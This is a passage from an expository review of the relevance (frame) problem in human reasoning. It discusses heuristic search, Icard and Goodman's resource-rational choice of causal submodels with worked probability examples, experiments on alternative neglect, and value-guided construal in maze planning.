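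Nobody can check every combination of new and remembered information to find the most relevant one, and the effort would cancel out the benefit. Sperber and Wilson suggest that the mind starts with whatever is easiest to notice and interprets it using whatever comes most readily to mind. In their example, a cook planning dinner for Granny easily remembers that she loves Italian food and complains about always getting kedgeree, and this settles the menu. The cook may also ask Grandpa whether Granny has already had veal this week, which takes only one question. Going through everything else she has ever said about food would take far longer and probably change little, so the cook stops there and misses her remark about the quality of veal.

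A mind also needs a way to tell when an easy path has stopped being useful. Hamlet could go on indefinitely because he had a single open-ended question to think about. Sperber and Wilson observe that people normally have several trains of thought competing for the same resources, and propose that the one with the greatest expected relevance wins. The mind can do this without calculating relevance if it is sensitive to small changes, as the body is when it adjusts muscular effort. A line of thought whose effect is growing gets more resources, and one that produces nothing loses them after a short grace period.

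Sperber and Wilson compare this process to climbing a hill blind, by feeling for a path that goes up and is not too rough. Such a climber can end up on a small hill near a mountain. They admit that the process would let many useless thoughts run too long and cut off others with great hidden potential. The one-step rule has much the same weakness, since both can abandon a search whose first steps bring no visible benefit. The period of grace helps if the useful connection is a step or two away, but not if it is ten steps away.

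Knowing when to stop is easier in conversation than when searching your own memory, because someone who speaks to you implies that what they have to say is worth your attention, and you have no such assurance about what is in your memory. In conversation, you can therefore look for a definite level of relevance and stop when you reach it.

### A short search in the wrong place

Fodor thought that appeals to heuristics missed the difficulty. In 2000 he argued that an agent would have to decide which heuristic to use, then how to make that decision, and so on without end, facing the relevance problem again each time. In 2008 he added that a rule for a certain kind of situation is no help until the agent has identified the situation, which already requires knowing what is relevant.

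Chow finds neither argument convincing. A few simple features of a problem could trigger a heuristic without the agent deciding which one to use, and a few cues could identify the situation. This would sometimes trigger the wrong heuristic, but people do make mistakes. Chow's own objection is that a short search need not find anything relevant. An agent that consulted the top three items on its grocery list for every problem would always keep its search short, but the search would almost never help.

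Chow therefore calls the appeal to satisficing "empty" as it stands. An agent that stops when it has found something good enough still needs to know what counts as good enough and recognise when it has found it, and these are judgements of relevance. The success of search engines and other programs does not settle the matter, because their designers had already worked out what was relevant to what. Fodor similarly complained that programmers decide which properties to include case by case, without any principle.

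The objection succeeds against any theory that offers only a limit. It is weaker against the value of computation, which favours questions whose answers could change the decision, and against Lieder and Griffiths's objective, on which the grocery-list method would score very badly because its results are poor. These theories distinguish a good short search from a bad one. But they only provide a standard for judging procedures, so Chow can still ask how an agent comes to have a good procedure.

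### What an organised memory explains

Chow argues that whether a short search works well depends on how the agent's knowledge is arranged. Suppose you are looking for *The Hound of the Baskervilles* in a bookcase of hundreds of books. If the books are arranged by author, you can go almost straight to Doyle. If they are arranged by subject, finding *Pride and Prejudice* shows that you are in the wrong section, and finding *Murder on the Orient Express* shows that you are getting close. If they are in no order, no search method will do much better than picking books at random.

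The way memory is organised can matter far more than the limit on how much of it is searched. The cook who picked fifty beliefs at random from a million had only about one chance in 2,000 of finding any of the ten that mattered. Suppose thinking of Granny narrows the field to a thousand beliefs that still include all ten. Fifty picked at random from these would include at least one of the ten about 40 per cent of the time, with no more searching than before.

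Sperber and Wilson try to explain this organisation by appealing to evolution and learning. People attend more to moving objects than to still ones, more to sudden noises than to constant ones, and more to their own children than to other people's, because these have been more useful to notice, over many generations or over one life. In the same way, facts that have often been useful together tend to come to mind together. If this is right, following the easiest path is a sound way to find the truth and also saves effort.

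Dan Chiappe and André Kukla objected to Sperber and Wilson that anyone can explain a successful search after the event by supposing that memory had grouped the right facts. Sperber and Wilson concede that they have no theory of memory of their own, but reply that their claims can be tested. If understanding a remark depends on two facts being grouped in memory, psychologists can check whether bringing one to mind makes the other easier to recall. This would test particular explanations, but it would not show how a mind works out which facts to group. Chow agrees that people manage this somehow and that nobody yet understands how.

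A single arrangement also can't suit every task. Shelving books by author makes the Sherlock Holmes stories easy to find, but someone who wants to know how good a detective Holmes was may also need a biography of Doyle and a book on real police work, which will be on other shelves. Memory is more flexible than a bookcase because one fact can have many links. Each added link makes some facts easier to reach but gives the agent one more path to consider.

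New connections are the hardest case for this account. The chemist August Kekulé credited his discovery of benzene's ring structure to a dream of a snake biting its own tail. Snakes and benzene had presumably never been useful to him together, so past usefulness doesn't explain why his memory linked them. The woman who suspects a burst pipe makes a similar but smaller leap. Learning can explain each association she follows, but not why she follows those rather than the many others that start from the wet grass.

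## Choosing which causal variables to reason with

The woman may remember that rain, dew, sprinklers, burst pipes and the neighbours' children can all make grass wet, but she still has to decide how many of these causes to consider while she works out which is most likely. Icard and Goodman (2015), in *A Resource-Rational Approach to the Causal Frame Problem*, treat this as a problem with a best solution. They assume that everything an agent knows about causes forms one very large causal network, and they ask which submodel, a smaller network made by dropping variables, the agent should use to answer a particular question. This extends resource-rational analysis, which had mostly compared ways of reasoning within a given model, to the choice of the model itself.

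### What the evidence makes irrelevant

One of their examples has four variables, each of which is true or false:

- A: Mary has lost the gloves she normally wears.
- B: Mary has brought her bicycle.
- C: Mary is going cycling.
- D: Mary has cycling gloves on.

Arrows run from C to B and from C to D, because going cycling leads Mary to take her bicycle and wear the gloves. An arrow also runs from A to D, because she might wear cycling gloves if she had lost her others. A query divides the variables into those the agent asks about, those it has observed (the evidence) and the rest. If the agent sees Mary wearing cycling gloves and wonders whether she has her bicycle, it is asking about B, its evidence is D, and the rest are A and C, which are unobserved.

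Suppose instead that Mary has told the agent she is going cycling. The gloves then provide no further information about the bicycle, since they were evidence for it only because they indicated that she was cycling. That is, C screens off B from D and A. The agent can drop D and A without changing its answer, and its reasoning then takes less computation, so the best submodel never includes variables that the evidence screens off from the question.

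New evidence can also make a variable relevant. If the agent has no information about Mary's gloves or her plans, whether she has lost her usual gloves doesn't affect how likely she is to have her bicycle. Once the agent sees her wearing cycling gloves, the lost pair becomes relevant, because she might be wearing the cycling gloves as a replacement and not to cycle. An agent therefore can't permanently label each variable as relevant or irrelevant to bicycles.

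### Measuring what a submodel loses

Most variables are neither screened off nor essential, so the agent needs to know how much it loses by dropping them. Icard and Goodman's main measure is the KL divergence, named after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler. If P(x) is the probability of an answer x in the full model, given the evidence, and P\*(x) is its probability in the submodel, then

KL(P ‖ P\*) = Σ P(x) log<sub>2</sub> [P(x) / P\*(x)]

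where Σ means adding up the terms for all possible answers. The result is in bits. It is zero if the two models agree, and infinite if the submodel rules out an answer that the full model considers possible. The best submodel is the one with the lowest value of

KL(P ‖ P\*) + cost of using the submodel

The cost might be a fixed amount for each variable, or might depend on how densely the arrows connect them.

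In the gloves example, let A and C each have a prior probability (the probability before any evidence) of 0.5. Each arrow has a weight of 1, where the weight is the probability that a cause that is present produces its effect. B and D can each also occur for some unlisted reason, with a background probability of 0.05.

In the full model, Mary is certain to wear cycling gloves if she is cycling, has lost her gloves, or both, which has probability 0.75. Otherwise, she wears them with probability 0.05. The total probability that she wears cycling gloves is therefore 0.7625, and the probability that she is cycling, given that she wears them, is 0.5/0.7625, or about 0.656. Adding the small chance that she has the bicycle but isn't cycling gives a probability of 0.673 that she has the bicycle.

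A submodel without A has only one good explanation for the gloves. The probability that she is cycling becomes 0.5/0.525, or about 0.952, and the probability that she has her bicycle becomes 0.955. Leaving out one cause therefore raises the conclusion from moderately likely to nearly certain.

The loss in bits is the extra penalty a forecaster would receive on average for using the submodel instead of the full model, if the penalty for giving probability p to what actually happens is log<sub>2</sub>(1/p). With the full model, the penalty is 0.571 if Mary has the bicycle and 1.612 if she does not, or 0.912 on average. With the submodel, it is 0.067 if she has it and 4.466 if she does not, or 1.506 on average. The difference of 0.594 bits is the KL divergence. The agent should therefore include A unless the resources this takes are worth more than 0.594 bits.

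These settings make A unusually important. Icard and Goodman found an average loss of 0.060 bits from leaving A out, across more than seven million combinations of priors and weights. An agent penalized 0.1 for each variable it includes would therefore usually do better without A, but in this example it would do much better with A.

### When a worse model gives better guesses

Icard and Goodman also compare the models by how well an agent acts on them. Suppose the agent earns 1 for guessing correctly whether Mary has her bicycle and 0 for guessing wrongly. It imagines one case, drawn at random from those in which Mary wears cycling gloves, and gives the answer that is true in that case, without calculating any probabilities.

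With the full model, this agent answers "bicycle" with probability 0.673, which is also the probability that "bicycle" is correct. It therefore guesses correctly with probability 0.673<sup>2</sup> + 0.327<sup>2</sup>, or about 0.560. With the submodel, it answers "bicycle" with probability 0.955, and its chance of being right rises to 0.673 × 0.955 + 0.327 × 0.045, or about 0.657. So the submodel leads to better guesses even though it is less accurate, and it also takes less computation.

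The gain comes from how the agent guesses. An agent that always chose the likelier answer would choose "bicycle" with either model and be right with probability 0.673. Sampling once from the full model does poorly because it often produces the less likely answer, and the submodel's exaggeration partly makes up for this. Taking the majority of three samples from the full model would raise the score only slightly, from 0.560 to 0.586.

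Exaggeration helps only if it favours the right answer. Suppose Mary seldom cycles, so that C has a prior of 0.1, and everything else stays the same. After seeing the gloves, the full model gives a probability of 0.216 that she has her bicycle, and the submodel gives 0.705. An agent that chooses the likelier answer would now be right 78 per cent of the time with the full model and 22 per cent with the submodel. Over all the settings Icard and Goodman tried, the agent that samples once lost 0.024 on average by leaving A out. For that agent, dropping A usually saves computation with little loss, but the improvement in the first example is not typical.

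### How many past days to include

Some full models are infinitely large. In a hidden Markov model, an unobserved state can change at each step and produces an observation each time. In Icard and Goodman's example, the state could be air pressure, either high or low, and the observation could be sun or cloud. The state stays the same from one day to the next with probability 0.9, and the observation matches it with probability 0.8. Today's pressure depends on yesterday's, which depends on the pressure the day before, and so on without end.

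A submodel includes only the most recent days. Before using the observation from the earliest of those days, it treats high and low pressure as equally likely. Suppose every day so far has been sunny and the agent wants to know whether the pressure is high today. The full model gives a probability of 0.964. If each day in the submodel costs 0.02, the results are as follows:

| Days included | Probability of high pressure | Loss in bits | Loss plus cost |
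|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.172 | 0.192 |
| 2 | 0.919 | 0.025 | 0.065 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.002 | 0.062 |
| 4 | 0.962 | 0.000 | 0.080 |

Three days are best, which matches what Icard and Goodman report for this model. They also varied the probability that the weather stays the same. One day was enough at probabilities up to 0.65, two days were best from 0.7 to 0.85, and three were best at 0.9 and 0.95. The past matters more when the weather is persistent, but even then the best submodel includes at most three days.

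The exact number depends on the penalty per day, which Icard and Goodman admit they chose arbitrarily. With a penalty of 0.03, two days would be best in the table. The theory therefore needs a separate estimate of how much mental effort each variable takes before it can predict how many variables people will use.

Weather is also an easy case because the days come in order. An agent can add them one at a time, starting with the most recent, so it never has to consider including last Tuesday without last Wednesday. With thirty days, there are only thirty submodels to compare. The possible causes of a wet lawn have no such order, and thirty of them would have over a billion subsets.

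### Which causes people leave out

If people choose their submodels well, they should leave out causes mainly where doing so does little harm. Psychologists had already found that people often ignore other possible causes of an event, a tendency called alternative neglect. Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman (2010), in *Neglect of Alternative Causes in Predictive but Not Diagnostic Reasoning*, compared this neglect in predictions from cause to effect and in diagnoses from effect to cause.

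In the first experiment, 265 mental-health practitioners on a training course were split into two groups. One group judged how likely a patient with depression was to show lethargy, and the other judged how likely a patient with lethargy was to have depression. The next day, both groups answered the same question again after being told that the patient had no other condition that could cause lethargy. This information should make lethargy less likely in the prediction, because it rules out other causes, and make depression more likely in the diagnosis.

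Two further experiments used students. In one, they judged how likely people's actions were to achieve their goals, or how likely it was that a person who had achieved a goal had used a particular means. The other concerned properties that pass from one thing to another, as a drug addiction may pass from a mother to her baby. In these experiments, different students answered the questions with and without the other causes ruled out. The average ratings were:

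| Participants and scale | Prediction | Prediction, other causes ruled out | Diagnosis | Diagnosis, other causes ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practitioners, 1–10 | 6.9 | 6.8 | 5.9 | 6.7 |
| Students, goals, 0–100 | 59.2 | 58.8 | 54.7 | 83.3 |
| Students, passing on a property, 0–100 | 74.7 | 75.8 | 69.3 | 93.9 |

Ruling out the other causes did not reliably change people's predictions in any experiment, so they had apparently not been considering those causes when predicting. But it raised their diagnostic estimates in every experiment. The students' diagnoses, but not their predictions, also depended on how strong the other causes were.

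One explanation is that the other causes did not come to mind. Fernbach and Rehder (2013), in *Cognitive shortcuts in causal inference*, tested this by showing people those causes. They taught 96 students about invented categories, such as a type of star called a Myastar. The students learned that high density gives a Myastar many planets with a probability of either 40 or 80 per cent, depending on the group. They also learned that when density is not high, other causes produce one effect 25 per cent of the time and another effect 75 per cent of the time. The students kept a printed diagram of this information while they answered.

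When density has a strength of 40 per cent, the correct prediction is 55 per cent with the weak alternatives and 85 per cent with the strong ones. The students' predictions did not differ between the two cases, although their diagnoses averaged 15.1 on a 20-point scale with weak alternatives and 13.9 with strong ones. They used the information correctly when asked about stars that lacked high density, so they had understood it, and poor memory can't be the whole explanation.

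### Whether the neglect is reasonable

Icard and Goodman compared these findings with the losses their theory predicts, using a network with one effect and two causes. When the agent predicts the effect, ignoring the second cause loses 0.357 bits on average. When it diagnoses the first cause, ignoring the second leaves no other explanation for the effect, so the first becomes certain and the loss is infinite. The loss is finite if the effect sometimes occurs by itself, averaging 0.916 bits if this happens 5 per cent of the time and 1.740 bits if it happens 1 per cent of the time. On these figures, an agent that had to save effort would do better to ignore alternative causes when predicting than when diagnosing, as people do.

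Much of this difference comes from how Icard and Goodman treat the diagnostic submodel. Their examples are consistent with a submodel that gives the cause a probability of 0.95 whenever the effect occurs, however rare the cause is. Suppose a cause has a prior of 0.1 and produces the effect 30 per cent of the time, while an alternative produces it 90 per cent of the time. Once the effect has occurred, the full model gives the cause a probability of 0.103. A submodel that always gives 0.95 loses 3.41 bits, while one that uses the prior, as in the gloves example, gives 0.427 and loses only 0.37. Ignoring the alternative when predicting loses 1.29 bits in the same case, so when the diagnostic submodel uses the prior, neglect does more harm in prediction than in diagnosis. Using priors throughout would lower the average diagnostic loss considerably, which makes this explanation of people's behaviour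 weaker than the averages suggest.

The explanation also depends on how people reach their answers. Icard and Goodman found that an agent guessing from a single sample loses more, on average, by neglecting alternatives in predictions than in diagnoses, which is the opposite of what the explanation requires. They infer that if people are resource-rational here, they must be using many samples or another method that closely approximates the exact probabilities.

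Fernbach and Rehder's results are also hard to reconcile with the idea that people choose a submodel for each question. If a cause has a strength of 80 per cent, ignoring all the others can make a prediction too low by at most 20 percentage points. If its strength is 40 per cent, the error can reach 60 points. People who chose a submodel for each question would take more care in the second case, but the students neglected the alternatives equally in both. This neglect can even lead people to treat evidence for a conclusion as evidence against it. In an earlier study that Fernbach and Rehder describe, some participants learned that a newspaper had endorsed a single Republican candidate before the 2010 congressional elections in the United States. They were less willing to bet on the Republicans winning the House of Representatives than participants who had been given no evidence, apparently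 because thinking about one weak cause kept them from considering stronger ones.

Icard and Goodman suggest that people may choose a submodel for a whole type of question, such as prediction, rather than for each question. Fernbach and Rehder similarly suggest that people may have learned from experience that neglect usually does less damage in predictions. This would fit Lieder and Griffiths's view that people learn good procedures in advance, and it would explain why people make the same error even when it is large.

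The direction of reasoning alone does not explain the rest of Fernbach and Rehder's evidence. In their second experiment, the alternative cause was a specific, named feature of the category, and students did not know whether it was present. They now neglected its strength in diagnoses as well as predictions. In the third experiment, another 48 students took the alternative's strength into account in both directions when they were told it was definitely present. The difficulty of reasoning with the alternative seems to matter. Students who are unsure whether it is present have to multiply its strength by the probability that it is. These results support the general idea that people save effort, but suggest that the effort a variable requires can matter more than the accuracy it would add.

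### Searching backwards from the question

Icard and Goodman describe their analysis as a "god's eye" view because scoring a submodel by their measure requires the full model's answer. In *The Causal Frame Problem*, Nobandegani and Psaromiligkos (2017) propose a method that an agent could follow without that answer. Their agent reasons while it searches for relevant variables. They object to any procedure in which the agent must find all the relevant variables before it starts to reason. In the weather example, infinitely many days are relevant, so such an agent would never start reasoning.

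The method relies on the fact that causes come before their effects. Each variable in the network has a position in time, and the agent works backwards:

1. It chooses a point in time shortly before the event it is asking about. Starting from that event, and from any evidence later than the chosen point, it retrieves causes until it reaches ones that lie before the point.
2. It works out the probability of the answer for every combination of values that those earliest causes could have, taking into account the evidence it has retrieved.
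3. It takes the lowest and highest of these probabilities as bounds. The true probability is a weighted average of them all, so it must lie somewhere between the two.
4. If the bounds are too far apart, it moves the point further back and repeats the process.

The order in time makes it safe to stop early. Evidence from before the retrieved causes can affect the answer only through those causes, and the agent has already allowed for every value they could have. Older evidence can therefore narrow the bounds but cannot prove them wrong.

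In the weather example, suppose again that every day has been sunny, and that the agent now asks whether the pressure will be high tomorrow. The full model gives a probability of 0.872. The agent finds the following bounds:

| Steps back | Earliest day whose pressure it considers | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Today | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 2 | Yesterday | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| 3 | The day before yesterday | 0.64 | 0.87 |

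After three steps, the lower bound is above 0.5. An agent that only needs the likelier answer can stop there, because no earlier weather could change that answer. This is a more definite answer to Hamlet's problem than a limit on effort, which could stop the agent before it knew whether more steps would change its choice.

The method saves much less when a network is wide instead of long. In the gloves example, one step back from the bicycle leads to cycling, and one step back from the gloves leads to both cycling and the lost pair, so the agent has already retrieved the whole network. If an event had twenty independent causes, a single step would retrieve them all, with over a million combinations of values. The bounds are also correct only if the network is correct. If the woman's network does not list a burst pipe among the causes of wet grass, searching backwards will not find it, and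 she cannot tell from the bounds that it is missing.

This method retrieves every direct cause, so it cannot by itself produce alternative neglect. An agent predicting how many planets a star has would retrieve the other causes along with density. Nobandegani and Psaromiligkos allow that later reasoning could give some of the retrieved causes too little weight, but they also question whether the neglect is real.

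### Later tests of alternative neglect

In experiments published in 2014 by Björn Meder and colleagues, people took alternative causes into account correctly when making predictions. Denise Cummins argued the same year that the usual question, which asks how likely an effect is given a certain cause, is misleading because people may think it asks what that cause would do by itself. Other causes would then be irrelevant, and ignoring them would be no mistake. When Cummins reworded the question to match the mathematical model more closely, people's estimates came closer to the correct ones.

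Cummins also found that people's predictions depend much more on disablers, which are conditions that stop a cause from working, than on alternative causes. For example, a flat battery stops a car from starting when someone turns the key. Researchers who leave disablers out of their calculations may therefore wrongly attribute a low estimate to neglect of alternative causes.

This is a serious objection to the experiments with familiar situations, in which people can think of their own disablers and interpret the question differently. It applies less to Fernbach and Rehder's experiments, because they told students how strong each cause was and stressed that this strength was the cause's own power to produce the effect. Even then, a student could have thought the question was about high density alone. Alternative neglect probably does occur, but its size seems to depend heavily on the wording.

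People sometimes neglect alternative explanations in diagnosis too. Hayes, Hawkins and Newell (2016) gave people a diagnostic problem and let them look up the information needed to solve it. Most did not spontaneously look up the information about the alternative. Cruz, Hahn and colleagues (2020) describe a related error in *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence*. The gloves Mary is wearing could be explained by her cycling or by her having lost her usual pair. An agent who learns that she has lost her usual pair should become less confident that she is cycling. People usually adjust in this direction, but by less than the causal network implies.

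People also make the opposite mistake of using variables they could drop without losing accuracy. *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure* (2024) reports that this happens in many kinds of experiment, however people learn about the network. In a network like Mary's, they would tend to let the gloves affect their judgement about the bicycle even after learning for certain that she was cycling. An agent that chose its submodel by Icard and Goodman's rule would never do this, since a screened-off variable takes effort to include and adds no accuracy.

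There are two ways to defend the rule. Nobandegani and Psaromiligkos cite Juhwa Park and Steven Sloman, who concluded that people do respect screening off once researchers correctly identify the network they have in mind. Someone may suspect, for example, that two effects share a mechanism the experimenter never mentioned. *A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning* (2025) instead attributes the error to how people reason. In its model, the mind starts from a typical case, such as one in which everything in the network is present, and imagines a few variations on it. With so few samples, the typical case still has too much influence, so things that usually go together seem related even when the evidence screens them off. If this is right, people may have a suitable model and still get the wrong answer, and we could not tell from their answers alone which variables they had included.

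A more direct test is to let people choose what to include. In *What Is Worth Representing*, Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026) gave 70 people a game about flasks with three properties: temperature, colour and weight. The players changed one property at a time to learn how it affected the others, then tried to bring certain properties to target levels. Before each change, they chose whether to observe the results in coarse, medium or fine detail. Finer observations distinguished more values but were noisier.

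Players chose medium detail 43 per cent of the time, fine 38 per cent and coarse 19 per cent. Between the earlier and later tasks, the share of medium choices rose from 35 to 46 per cent, while coarse choices fell from 25 to 17 per cent. People who were only trying to save effort would have moved towards coarse detail. Players who chose medium detail more often also reached slightly more of their targets, though this was only a correlation. Dai and colleagues predicted the players' choices best with a measure of how much a change to a model increases what an agent can go on to model and achieve. This measure did better than measures of how much an observation reduces uncertainty about the world. This suggests that accuracy, which KL divergence measures, may be the wrong thing to weigh against the resources a model uses when an agent has a goal. But the players had only three levels of detail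 to choose from, and the experimenters had already picked out the flasks and the properties that mattered.

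## Choosing which parts of a task to plan with

An agent with a goal, like the players in the flask game, may not need an accurate model, as long as the model leads to a good plan. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022) built a theory on this idea in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*. Most earlier work on planning assumed that the planner has a complete, fixed representation of the task and saves effort by examining only some sequences of actions. A chess player, for example, might look only three moves ahead. But a player can also ignore the pieces on the far side of the board, which makes every sequence easier to work out. Ho and colleagues call a task simplified in this way a construal, and their theory value-guided construal.

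### Planning in one model and acting in another

In the theory, a task consists of states, including a starting state, and actions, transitions and utilities. In a maze, the state is the square the player is on and the actions are the four arrow keys. The transitions give the probability of reaching each square when the player presses a given key on a given square. Each step has a utility of −1 until the player reaches the goal.

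The transitions combine several separate causes and effects. One effect is that pressing a key moves the player, and each obstacle adds the effect of blocking the way. A construal, c, is a subset of these effects. Its transitions are

P<sub>c</sub>(s′ | s, a) ∝ ∏ φ<sub>i</sub>(s′ | s, a)

where each φ<sub>i</sub> belongs to one effect in the construal and gives a number from 0 to 1 to each square s′ that could follow from taking action a on square s. The agent multiplies these numbers and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

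Suppose the player is just to the left of an obstacle and presses the right arrow. The effect of pressing the key gives a probability of 0.99999 to moving right and 0.00001 to staying put. If the obstacle gives 0 to moving into its square and 1 to staying put, the products are 0 and 0.00001, which become 0 and 1 after rescaling, so the player expects to stay put. If the construal leaves the obstacle out, the player expects to walk through it.

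The agent works out the best plan for its construal but has to carry it out in the real task. Ho and colleagues give the example of someone moving a coffee table. A person who thinks only about pulling the table may make a plan that looks perfect, then back into the couch. The value of representation takes this into account:

VOR(c) = U(π<sub>c</sub>) − |c|

Here π<sub>c</sub> is the plan made with the construal, U(π<sub>c</sub>) is its expected utility in the real task, and |c| is the number of effects included. Icard and Goodman's measure also subtracts a penalty for each variable, but it subtracts it from accuracy, whereas an error lowers the value of representation only if it makes the plan worse. Someone who ignores the couch has a false model of the room, but this does no harm if the table is nowhere near the couch.

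### A maze with three obstacles

Suppose the direct route to a goal takes six steps, but obstacle A blocks it. Obstacle B blocks an eight-step detour, and a ten-step detour is open. Obstacle C is not on any of these routes. An agent that runs into an obstacle missing from its construal keeps pushing against it, for a total penalty of 100. (In Ho and colleagues' calculations, each step counts 1 per cent less than the one before, so the penalty for being stuck for ever is also 100.) Each obstacle included in the construal adds a penalty of 1.

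| Obstacles included | Route planned | Utility in the real maze | Value of representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Direct | −100 | −100 |
| A | 8-step detour | −100 | −101 |
| B | Direct | −100 | −101 |
| C | Direct | −100 | −101 |
| A and B | 10-step detour | −10 | −12 |
| A and C | 8-step detour | −100 | −102 |
| B and C | Direct | −100 | −102 |
| A, B and C | 10-step detour | −10 | −13 |

The best construal includes A and B, although the agent never touches either. Also including C leads to the same route but uses more of the agent's resources.

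Adding either A or B alone to an empty construal lowers its value by 1, but adding both raises it by 88. An agent that added one obstacle at a time, and kept it only if the value rose, would therefore keep neither. Gryz's example of the frozen bomb has the same difficulty.

A post introducing the study, which has the same title, describes an informal test that works in the opposite direction, by removing each obstacle in turn and checking whether the best route changes. Removing A would open the direct route and removing B would open the eight-step detour, while removing C would change nothing, so the test gives the right answer here. It can fail if two obstacles block the same route. If a fourth obstacle, D, stood behind A on the direct route, removing only one of them would leave the route blocked. The test would then classify both as irrelevant, and an agent that ignored both would walk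 into A. The value of representation avoids this mistake because it scores whole subsets of obstacles, and the best ones include B and either A or D.

To predict behaviour, Ho and colleagues assume that people usually choose a good construal but sometimes choose a worse one. The probability of choosing a construal c is proportional to exp(VOR(c)/0.1). The predicted probability that someone includes an obstacle is the total probability of all the construals that contain it. In the three-obstacle maze, A and B are almost certain to be included, while C has about one chance in 22,000. If D is added to the maze, A and D each have a probability of about 0.5.

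### What people noticed and remembered

In the first experiment, 161 people guided a circle through twelve mazes, each with a fixed cross-shaped wall and seven obstacles that stayed visible throughout. After each maze, they rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. Their ratings, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.133 on average for each standard deviation increase in the model's prediction.

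People might notice an obstacle because they walk past it, even if it played no part in their plan. So in another experiment, with 162 people, the obstacles became invisible at the first step but still blocked the way. Half the trials ended after two steps, and the players then gave their ratings immediately. The model still predicted the ratings, even on these shortened trials.

Obstacles that affect a route are often close to it, but distant obstacles can be relevant and nearby ones irrelevant. In the three-obstacle maze, someone who takes the ten-step detour may never go near B, while C could be right beside the path. Ho and colleagues designed four mazes with relevant obstacles far from the best route and tested the memory of 78 people. After each maze, the players saw a green obstacle and a yellow one, chose the one that had been in the maze and rated their confidence. The model predicted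 both their accuracy and their confidence. An increase of one standard deviation in its prediction multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.9.

Two control groups answered the same questions without planning a route. In the first group, 88 people looked at the mazes as patterns while waiting for a red dot to appear. They saw each pattern for as long as one of the original players had studied it before moving. In the second group, 80 people followed a trail of "breadcrumbs" along a path an original player had taken.

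The model still predicted the original players' answers after Ho and colleagues adjusted for the control groups' answers. Its coefficient for recall accuracy fell only slightly, from 0.648 to 0.58. The coefficient for confidence fell much further, from 0.104 to 0.039, as did the coefficient for awareness, from 0.175 to 0.054, in a separate group who rated their awareness of the same obstacles. Recall accuracy is therefore the strongest of the memory results, since seeing the maze and following the path seem to account for little of the pattern in what people correctly remembered but much of the pattern in their awareness and confidence.

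Ho and colleagues also tried to observe planning as it happened by hiding the obstacles and letting players reveal them one at a time with the mouse. They tested 167 people on the original mazes and 179 on the four special ones. Players were more likely to reveal the obstacles that the model included, and looked at them for longer. But a player has to reveal an obstacle before judging whether it can be left out, so the players may have found the relevant ones by tracing possible routes from the start. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues later matched these mouse movements more closely with a model that adds obstacles while it plans, in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (2026).

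### Relevance, nearness and search

Even people who plan with every obstacle might notice some more than others because those obstacles come up more often in their search for a route. To test this, Ho and colleagues ran two search programs that had access to the whole maze and counted how often each program encountered each obstacle. They also measured how far each obstacle was from places such as the start, the goal and the player's path. Altogether, they compared value-guided construal with ten alternative predictors.

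The version of the model used for this comparison lets the agent revise its construal as the plan proceeds and penalizes the agent only for the effects it adds. So an obstacle that matters for a long stretch of the route scores higher than one that matters for only a few steps.

They put all the predictors into one statistical model and removed them one at a time. The table shows how much each removal worsened the AIC, a score that balances a model's fit against its number of predictors. A larger number means the predictor contributed more.

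| What people did | Without value-guided construal | Without the strongest alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Rated awareness, obstacles always visible | 499 | 1,080 (distance from path taken) |
| Rated awareness, planned in advance | 280 | 508 (distance from path taken) |
| Rated awareness, stopped after two steps | 204 | 244 (distance from best path) |
| Recalled obstacles, special mazes | 112 | 6 (distance from path taken) |
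| Rated confidence, special mazes | 179 | 9 (distance from centre) |
| Rated awareness, special mazes | 484 | 72 (distance from path taken) |
| Revealed obstacles, original mazes | 292 | 163 (distance from best path) |
| Revealed obstacles, special mazes | 181 | 94 (overlap with the best routes through an empty maze) |

In the original mazes, an obstacle's distance from the path predicted people's awareness of it better than its relevance did. Relevance was far more important in the mazes that Ho and colleagues designed to separate the two. The results therefore show that relevance has its own effect, but not that it usually matters more than distance.

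The two search programs did little to improve predictions of awareness and memory, though one helped predict which obstacles people revealed with the mouse. This counts against the idea that people plan the way these programs do. Attention could still be a by-product of planning, because a different kind of search might run into the same obstacles that value-guided construal selects.

### How attention spreads to nearby obstacles

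In the model, the positions of other obstacles affect whether an obstacle is included only through the routes they block. Human attention is less precise. Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues (2026), in *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, reanalysed two of the original sets of awareness ratings and tested another 35 people in a laboratory. These participants studied each maze for six seconds, while an eye tracker checked that they kept their eyes on its centre, and then navigated it from memory.

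People who were aware of one obstacle tended to be aware of its nearest neighbours too, even after the researchers accounted for each obstacle's relevance according to the model. Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues call this attentional overspill. In the three-obstacle maze, C would be more likely to attract attention if it stood next to A. People's ratings also matched the model more closely when the relevant obstacles were mostly on the left or mostly on the right, which fits earlier evidence that people can direct their attention to one side of what they see.

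They then added a "spotlight" to value-guided construal by averaging the prediction for each obstacle with those for its neighbours within three squares. Suppose the original model gives an obstacle a probability of 0.1 and two neighbours probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8. With equal weights, the spotlight raises the prediction for the first obstacle to 0.6. It can also lower the prediction for a relevant obstacle surrounded by irrelevant ones. This version fitted the ratings better in all three sets of data, but in the new experiment it helped only with mazes whose relevant obstacles were on both sides.

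Some people showed almost no overspill, while others repeatedly favoured one side of the maze even when the relevant obstacles were on both sides. A single best construal for each maze cannot account for these differences.

Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues found that people navigated mazes faster on trials where their awareness ratings departed further from the model. This is awkward for the theory, because if a good construal makes planning easier, people might be expected to be faster when their awareness matches the model. The researchers suggest that other features of the maze, such as having the relevant obstacles on one side, affected both the ratings and the speed. Nearly everyone also solved the mazes quickly and by a near-optimal route, so a better construal could not have improved performance much. Still, the experiments provide much better evidence about what people notice than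 about whether noticing it helps them.

### Keeping a simplification for too long

In the 1940s, the psychologist Karl Duncker gave people a candle, some matches and a box of tacks, and asked them to fix the lit candle to a wall. The solution is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle in it. Many people missed this because they thought of the box only as a container for the tacks. Psychologists call this functional fixedness, a failure to see that an object could be useful in an unfamiliar way.

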